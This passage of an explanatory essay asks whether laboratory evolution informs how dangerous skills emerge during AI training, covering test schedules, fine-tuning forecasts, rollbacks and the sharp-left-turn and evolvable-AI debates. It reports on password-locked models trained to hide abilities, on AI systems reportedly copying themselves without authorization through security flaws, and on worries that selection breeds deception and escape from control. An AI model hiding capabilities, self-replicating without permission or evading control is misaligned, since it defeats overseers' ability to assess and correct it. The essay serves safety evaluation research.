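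| Test after light fine-tuning | A little more training would produce the skill | A skill for which nobody has good training examples | The fine-tuning teaches something the planned training never would |
| Internal measure | A known component of the skill is forming | A skill that uses an unknown mechanism | The component forms for another purpose |

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced this forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They asked whether models that still did no better than guessing at a task could be used to predict when a stronger model would succeed. They found that models too weak to do the task from a prompt begin to beat chance after fine-tuning on it, and that more training examples make this possible for even weaker models.

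Researchers make the forecast by measuring how far the threshold moves as they fine-tune on fewer examples. Suppose models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples begin to succeed once their pretraining loss falls to 2.2. With 500 examples they need a loss of 2.1, and with 50 they need 2.0. If each tenfold cut in examples continues to lower the threshold by 0.1, a model with only five examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, should begin to succeed at a loss of 1.9. Researchers can make this prediction before any model has reached 1.9. Snell and colleagues used the same reasoning but fitted a more flexible curve.

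Researchers tested the method on four standard question sets, covering exam subjects, arithmetic word problems, common sense and grammar. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If this also worked within a single training run, tests a quarter of the way through could predict the finished model's abilities. It may not, because a mid-run checkpoint still has a high learning rate and may be about to train on different data.

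The amount of fine-tuning a model needs is related to its potential, but can be a poor measure of it. At the start of training, a large model may be certain to learn to copy text and still need a great deal of training to do it. Another model might need only 50 examples to learn a laboratory procedure but have no chance of learning it in the rest of its run, because the remaining data contains no chemistry. For the second model, a fine-tuning test would raise a false alarm about what the planned training will produce, but would correctly warn of what a thief could do with the weights.

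Mao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how early such a warning can come. Short runs of reinforcement learning reliably brought out the skill nearly 1 trillion tokens before the last pretraining checkpoints, which still scored no higher than 5 percent without the extra training. But for a time in between, the short runs succeeded less often, so a developer who tested then might have concluded that the skill was further away.

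Whether such a test forecasts a capability or reveals an existing one depends on how much training counts as "light". A developer can avoid having to define the word by reporting how much training each checkpoint needs to show the capability, and tracking whether that amount falls.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on biology to find out how capable malicious users could make that model, and did not try to predict what later models could do.

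The method depends on good examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden abilities without the password. When no demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning still often worked, but according to the paper, fine-tuning might then be unreliable. This is a serious problem for the CB-2 threshold, because only the rare specialists whom the model would replace could write good demonstrations. Collecting those demonstrations would also create a dangerous dataset.

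### A skill that appears between two tests

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, a skill goes from absent to strong in two days, and the developer tests the model every ten days. For simplicity, assume that a test can detect even the first trace of the skill.

If the rise begins just after the test on day 40, the skill reaches full strength by day 42, eight days before the developer finds it on day 50. If the rise is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait from the first trace to the next test is five days, and there is an 80 percent chance that the skill is already at full strength when a test first detects it.

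More frequent tests shorten the wait but give more chances for a false alarm. The last column below assumes that each test has an independent one percent chance of finding a skill that is not there:

| Time between tests | Number of tests | Longest time from first trace to a test | Longest time at full strength before a test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 10 days | 8 days | 10% |
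| 5 days | 20 | 5 days | 3 days | 18% |
| 2 days | 50 | 2 days | None | 39% |
| 1 day | 100 | 1 day | None | 63% |

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so tests on them will often produce the same errors, and the chance of at least one false alarm is probably lower than if the errors were independent. For the same reason, repeating a test on the next checkpoint confirms a result less strongly than running a different test on the same checkpoint.

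Each test also takes three days to run and interpret. If training continues during that time, every delay in the table grows by three days. Even with daily testing, the skill could be at full strength for up to two days before anyone knew. Pausing training until the results arrive removes the extra three days, but a hundred three-day pauses would quadruple the length of the run.

Tests of present performance cannot give a warning before the first trace, however often the developer runs them. A fine-tuning test can. If it detects the skill M days before the first trace, tests are D days apart and results take r days, the developer is certain to have a warning in time when

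M ≥ D + r

If a model is tested every ten days and results take three days, a warning sign must be detectable at least 13 days before the skill begins to appear to guarantee advance warning. If it is detectable 15 days before, the warning arrives two to 12 days ahead of the skill. If it is detectable only five days before, the chance of any advance warning is 20 percent. Anthropic used similar logic in its old policy, which combined tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute with a sixfold safety margin.

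The developer does not know M in advance and would have to estimate it from earlier runs or smaller models. Fine-tuning also takes more compute than an ordinary test. Anthropic's early policy suggested using one percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities. Ten rounds that each used one percent of the whole run's compute would add up to ten percent.

Testing at equal intervals suits pretraining better than the later stages. For the larger Olmo 3 model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine of the 56 days, so testing after every tenth of the total time would put only one or two tests in those stages. Yet models have learned to cheat within a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning. A separate schedule for each stage would make more sense.

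How much a delay matters depends on the skill. A model that can help make a weapon poses little danger while it is untested on a secure cluster with no users, but one that can break into computers may be dangerous immediately if its training allows it to run code. This is why OpenAI tightened its training environments before Astra was finished.

### Saving checkpoints and going back

Developers can save many more checkpoints than they test, especially if most of them hold only the weights. If the test on day 50 finds a new skill, the developer can search the copies saved since day 40 by repeated halving, as Baherwani and colleagues did. Three or four tests are enough to find the day the skill appeared, provided it did not come and go.

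Saved copies are also useful when someone invents a better test. Blount could look for citrate users in samples the laboratory had frozen years before anyone suspected they were there, and developers could check old checkpoints for abilities nobody knew to test for at the time. Developers would still find the ability late, but they would learn which earlier signs might have given a warning and could look for them in the next run.

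A developer who finds a dangerous skill on day 50 could also return to day 40 and resume training. The model would lose the skill at once, but might well regain it. If the developer resumes from a full checkpoint with the same data in the same order, training will repeat itself apart from small rounding differences, and the skill will probably reappear around day 50. If the developer reshuffles the remaining data, the chance that the skill reappears by day 100 is the potential at day 40.

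That potential may already be high, because it can rise long before the skill appears. Ferguson and Lalejini's first population found the solution at generation 75. Restarting it from generation 60 would have barely lowered the chance of success, while restarting from just before generation 39 would have cut it to about one percent. A developer who goes back only to the last checkpoint where tests didn't find the skill may also not go back far enough. If every run of that size learns the skill, as with copying in the larger Pythia models, the potential was close to 100 percent from the start, so no checkpoint is early enough.

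In that case the developer has to change the training, for example by removing the text that teaches the skill. This works only if the developer has identified the cause, and it may also remove useful knowledge. Fine-tuning tests on the saved checkpoints could help to choose a starting point. If the checkpoint from day 30 needs much less fine-tuning to learn the skill than the one from day 20, that would suggest going back to day 20. Full replays would give a better answer, but they cost far too much in the middle of a large project.

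Returning from day 50 to day 40 wastes a tenth of the run, which is a large loss if the alarm was false. Pausing wastes less and gives staff time to confirm the result, but the model keeps the skill. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra describe pauses and stricter security but no return to an earlier checkpoint.

If the developer goes back, changes the data and reaches day 100 without the skill reappearing, they have still learned little about the new recipe, because one run without the skill is compatible with a potential of up to 95 percent. A short fine-tuning run may also be enough to give the finished model the skill. The developer would need to repeat the fine-tuning test before releasing the weights, because anyone who downloads them could do that fine-tuning.

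## Does evidence from laboratory evolution carry over to AI training?

The argument from laboratory evolution to AI training has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New traits in evolving populations can be sudden, dependent on history and prepared by changes nobody noticed.
2. Particular features of evolution cause this.
3. AI training shares those features.
4. So dangerous capabilities may appear during training in the same way.

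Laboratory evolution gives strong evidence that new traits can appear suddenly and depend on a population's history, but not that they usually do. Biologists study cases such as growth on citrate because they are striking. Most adaptation in Lenski's twelve populations is gradual, and all twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, and experiments on neural networks already support that possibility without evidence from biology. Small language models have learned to copy text in the interval between two consecutive checkpoints. The random seed has determined whether networks can add longer numbers, and two checkpoints with equal arithmetic scores have responded very differently to the same further training. But these results come from separate experiments on harmless skills. The comparison with evolution would be useful if it gave a reason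 to expect all three properties together in a dangerous capability. Whether it does depends on what causes those properties.

Biologists know less about what causes these traits than about the traits themselves. They showed that the *gltA* mutation mattered in the citrate population when they restored the original gene, but they have only indirect evidence about competition between lineages. Digital organisms also show sudden rises in potential, so bacterial chemistry is not essential. Digital organisms and bacteria share copying, mutation, selection and interacting instructions, and any of these could be responsible.

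### Waiting for rare mutations

Blount estimated that later clones mutated to use citrate at a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell. A flask that produces 500 million new cells a day would need, on average,

1 / (5 × 10⁸ × 6.6 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 3,000 days

or about eight years to produce one such mutant, which the next transfer might well leave behind.

Each step of gradient descent can change every weight, and the gradient sets the direction of each change, so training does not have to wait for a chance mutation. Training can also strengthen an ability long before the ability is useful. For example, if a small change raises the probability a model gives the right token from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 6.2, although the model still gets the answer wrong almost every time. Natural selection, by contrast, can favour a change only if it affects how many descendants a cell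 leaves, so it does not favour a slightly better transporter that still brings in too little citrate to be useful.

This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises in training than in evolution. It fails where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, a problem known as vanishing gradients. The online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* compares this problem to a population in which no available mutation improves fitness.

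Reinforcement learning is closer to waiting for a mutation, because the model has to produce a successful answer before training can reward it. If the model answers each question eight times and has a success rate of one in 1,000, all eight answers fail 99.2 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding partial success.

### Changes that depend on one another

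Mutations often depend on each other, as the *citT* duplication depended on *gltA*. Weights do too, because a network multiplies them together along each path from input to output. A toy model shows how this can make learning abrupt. Suppose the output is the product of k weights, each starting at 0.01, and gradient descent moves the output towards 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, each weight a changes at the rate

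da/dt = (1 − aᵏ) aᵏ⁻¹

With two weights, the output y follows dy/dt = 2y(1 − y), which is also the equation for a selective sweep with s = 2. Adding a third weight changes the timing dramatically:

| Weights multiplied together | Time for the output to reach 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.99 | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Three | 95 | 5.4 | 0.06 |

So three interdependent weights can produce a long plateau and then a sudden rise without any rare event. Real networks start from larger, random weights, and their plateaus can have other causes, but the example shows that performance can improve suddenly even when training follows a gradient.

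The order of changes matters less in AI training than in bacteria. Bacterial mutations arrive one at a time, and each has to persist in the population until the next one arrives. In the toy model, all the weights grow together, because training increases each one slightly as long as the others are not exactly zero. Order can still matter when the training data change. For example, some models trained on plain text for so long that they could no longer learn a particular skill in the time allowed.

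*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient descent as selection from a single pool of variation, the random patterns in the starting weights. Training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest, but adds no new ones. If this is right, much of the randomness in a training run comes at the start, whereas mutation keeps adding randomness to an evolving population. This description leaves out the random order of the data, which can also change how a run develops. The paper adds that a gradient in a new direction affects the whole network, so learning one task can destroy what the network had learned about another. A single mutation, by contrast, leaves the rest of the genome unchanged.

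### Competition and an unused resource

An ordinary training run has no rival lineages, but different ways of solving a task can compete inside one network. Suppose two routes contribute c₁ and c₂ to an output that should equal 1. With the same loss as before, the push on each route is proportional to

1 − (c₁ + c₂)

Once an easy shortcut supplies 0.95, a harder route receives only 5 percent of the push from training that it would have had alone. Similarly, better mutations for growth on glucose may have held back the early citrate users. But a losing lineage disappears along with its mutations, while a weak route can stay in the network and grow later. In grokking, for instance, a general method of addition grew while the network was relying on memorized answers.

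Citrate was also an unusually rich food source for the first cells that could use it well, and pretraining rarely offers a comparable reward for a new skill. A skill that raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the loss on that token by 3.9, but if only one token in a million requires the skill, the average loss falls by 0.0000039. Unlike a cell that can use a new food, a network does not multiply because it has found a new pattern.

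A loophole in the scoring of reinforcement learning is much more like the citrate, because each successful cheat makes further cheating more likely.

Lenski's laboratory was not trying to breed bacteria that could use citrate, whereas developers deliberately train models in programming, mathematics and many other subjects. They reward and test these skills regularly, so a sudden improvement is less likely to escape notice. Breaking into computers is close to ordinary programming, so developers can expect the two to improve together. Helping to design a new biological weapon is further from what developers intend to teach, but it could draw on the laboratory knowledge and planning skills they do teach. Similarly, the *gltA* mutation spread because it helped cells use acetate, and it later helped them evolve the ability to use citrate.

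A sceptic can use these differences to argue strongly that the evidence doesn't carry over. Gradients direct the changes, every weight can adapt at once, and larger models often learn a skill whatever their random seed, so training lacks most of what made the citrate-using bacteria improbable. A supporter can reply that interdependent changes alone can produce a sudden jump, and that reinforcement learning still has to wait for a lucky first success. The supporter can add that repeatability is little help to whoever trains the first model of a new size, because nobody has yet seen the skill appear at that size.

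### Human evolution and the "sharp left turn"

The best-known argument from evolution to AI is about humans. In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, predicted that an AI would at some point become capable in many fields at once, while the training that had kept it well behaved would fail to carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn". His main precedent was humans, who reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence.

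Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human capabilities jumped because culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned, and that AI development lacks such a cause. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. A brain that makes two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

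Pope wrote that AI would repeat this jump by the same mechanism only if a developer did three strange things: create an inner learning process whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He still thought AI could advance very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own training data.

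Some critics dispute Pope's biology because many animals already pass on what they have learned through teaching and imitation. Human culture may therefore have needed some further ingredient that nobody has identified. If so, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks it. Pope's defenders reply that animal teaching and imitation carry far less information than speech.

In January 2025, Steven Byrnes objected in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope explains only how people generate and share ideas, while scientific progress also requires them to select the good ideas and keep building on those. He wrote that publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree. AI systems have since come much closer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones and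 reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in about 88 hours. Verifying it by computer took another 17 hours. Testing a single model might not have revealed what so many could do together.

Training has also become slightly more like the process Pope described. If a step of reinforcement learning uses 250 answers of 10,000 tokens each, the model writes 2.5 million tokens of reasoning for every update to its weights. Anything it works out in an answer is lost when that answer ends, unless the update captures it. This is still far from a billionfold gap. The update also draws directly on the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot copy what an animal has learned into its genes.

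Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor comparison. He prefers to imagine a designer who sets up the conditions for humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes from this that the danger depends on how closely someone supervises the learning.

Pope asks what caused a jump and whether the same cause exists in AI. Those questions also apply to the citrate case, although his objection does not, because bacteria have no culture for a jump to depend on. For bacteria, the answer to the second question depends on the cause and differs between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

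### Is training more like selective breeding?

Some critics of the comparison with natural selection prefer to compare training to selective breeding. Developers choose the training data and decide what to reward, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Dogs became good companions because people kept selecting them for it. Developers also have more control than breeders, because they can train directly against an unwanted behaviour, while breeders have to wait for an animal that happens to lack it.

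In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the related argument that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems, as long as people select for obedience and helpfulness.

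Breeding is the better comparison for traits that developers choose to reward, and it suggests that these traits should improve fairly steadily. It is less reassuring about traits that nobody selects for. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, notes that domestication has unintended effects as well as intended ones and is sometimes reversible. Breeders may also fail to notice a trait they never test for.

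### AI systems that evolve

A separate dispute concerns AI systems that might themselves evolve. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn that current trends may soon produce systems whose components and learning rules undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In digital ecosystems, even very simple self-copying programs have evolved parasitism and deception.

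*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also warns that selecting AI systems for cognitive ability, as developers do, could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. Farmers breeding animals, by contrast, mostly selected for traits that had no effect on human control, such as the taste of milk.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that greater ability does not make an AI want to escape. He points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He also disputes an important example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. He counts this as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions are better. When many users select for different things,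 he regards them as many breeders rather than an ecosystem.

The two sides continued the argument in *PNAS* in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and, by exploiting security flaws, without authorization. They add that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Statistics support this second point, since a system that passes 1,000 independent tests could still, at 95 percent confidence, fail 0.3 percent of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that judging systems by behaviour carries some risk but notes that breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour until recently. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

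This dispute is mostly about selection among systems. The argument by Müller and his co-authors requires many systems that copy themselves, differ from one another and pass on their differences, whereas an ordinary training run changes a single network. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a skill will suddenly appear halfway through a run. Boudry could also be right about obedience, and an obedient model could still abruptly acquire a dangerous skill. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a test for evolvability that examines the whole system of agents around a model, so it addresses a different question from how one checkpoint behaves.

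Selection among systems can still affect which surprises reach the public. Suppose an unwanted skill appears in 10 percent of runs, and those runs also score highest on the developer's main tests. If the developer trains ten models and keeps the best, the chance that it has the skill is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch ten times, but comparing several versions of the later, cheaper stages of training could have the same effect.

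### Predicting surprises or knowing where to look

Using evolution to predict how often AI training will produce surprises is much harder to justify than using it as a source of hypotheses and methods for studying them. In the experiments on citrate users, computer programs and viruses, the share of populations that gained the new ability ranged from 0.3 percent to about 25 percent. These rates depend on the task, the conditions and when the experiment stopped, so their average would not be a sensible estimate for AI.

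Biologists struggle to forecast evolution itself. Wurm, Nichols and Evans (2026), in *Predicting Evolution*, write that "evolution defies forecasting". Their draft proposes a programme for ARIA, a British research funding agency, to find out whether that can change. ARIA has not yet funded it. The plan is to expose replicate populations of a small worm to heat or hydrogen peroxide and release genetic data from the first seven generations. Competing teams would then forecast which populations will still be alive at generation 22. If a share f of the populations survives and a team gave a particular population a probability p of surviving, its score would be

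ln(p / f) if the population survives, or ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)) if it dies out

A team that gives every population the average chance of survival scores zero overall, so a team with a positive total can tell the populations apart. If half survive, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.47 if the population survives and −0.92 if it does not. The same rule could score forecasts of which training runs will acquire a skill.

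Success with the worms would still leave rare innovations, such as growth on citrate, largely untested. The worm populations start with abundant genetic variation, and the researchers would keep adding worms from the original stock, so most of the change would come from reshuffling existing variants. The American Genetic Association expects missing data or randomness to place some lasting limits on evolutionary forecasts. Better measurements can help only with missing data.

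Anyone who uses evolution to predict how often AI training will produce surprises should commit to a figure in advance. They might predict, for example, that at least one in ten skills will appear abruptly, late in training and with only some random seeds. It would count against that prediction if nearly every skill appeared gradually and with every seed in repeated runs, or if forecasts based on earlier networks were consistently more accurate.

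The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes this last objection in the *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* discussion. 1a3orn argues that even a little knowledge of neural networks makes the comparison with evolution unnecessary, and that finding parallels after the fact is weak evidence that the comparison can predict anything. When another participant likened grokking to the bursts of rapid change in the fossil record, 1a3orn replied that those bursts come from changing conditions, whereas networks grok on data that stay the same. Others in the discussion doubt that anyone yet knows enough about networks to do without such comparisons.

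Evolution can be a useful source of hypotheses about training even if the two are not closely alike, because researchers can test each hypothesis directly in networks. Researchers were already splitting training runs of image classifiers to study where the copies ended up, so they did not need biology to think of restarting a run. The more distinctive ideas from biology are to count how often a rare outcome recurs from each starting point, and to look for its causes in changes that seem unrelated to it.

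Those suggestions could also prove unhelpful. If researchers replayed training for many skills and found that potential rose only when test scores or known progress measures rose too, replays would add little to tests that need much less compute. If engineered replays showed that the preparation always consisted of parts of the skill itself, looking for the equivalent of a *gltA* mutation would waste effort. The BERT models that formed their grammar structure sooner after being prevented from building it are an early sign that indirect preparation exists, but that result rests on three seeds per setting.
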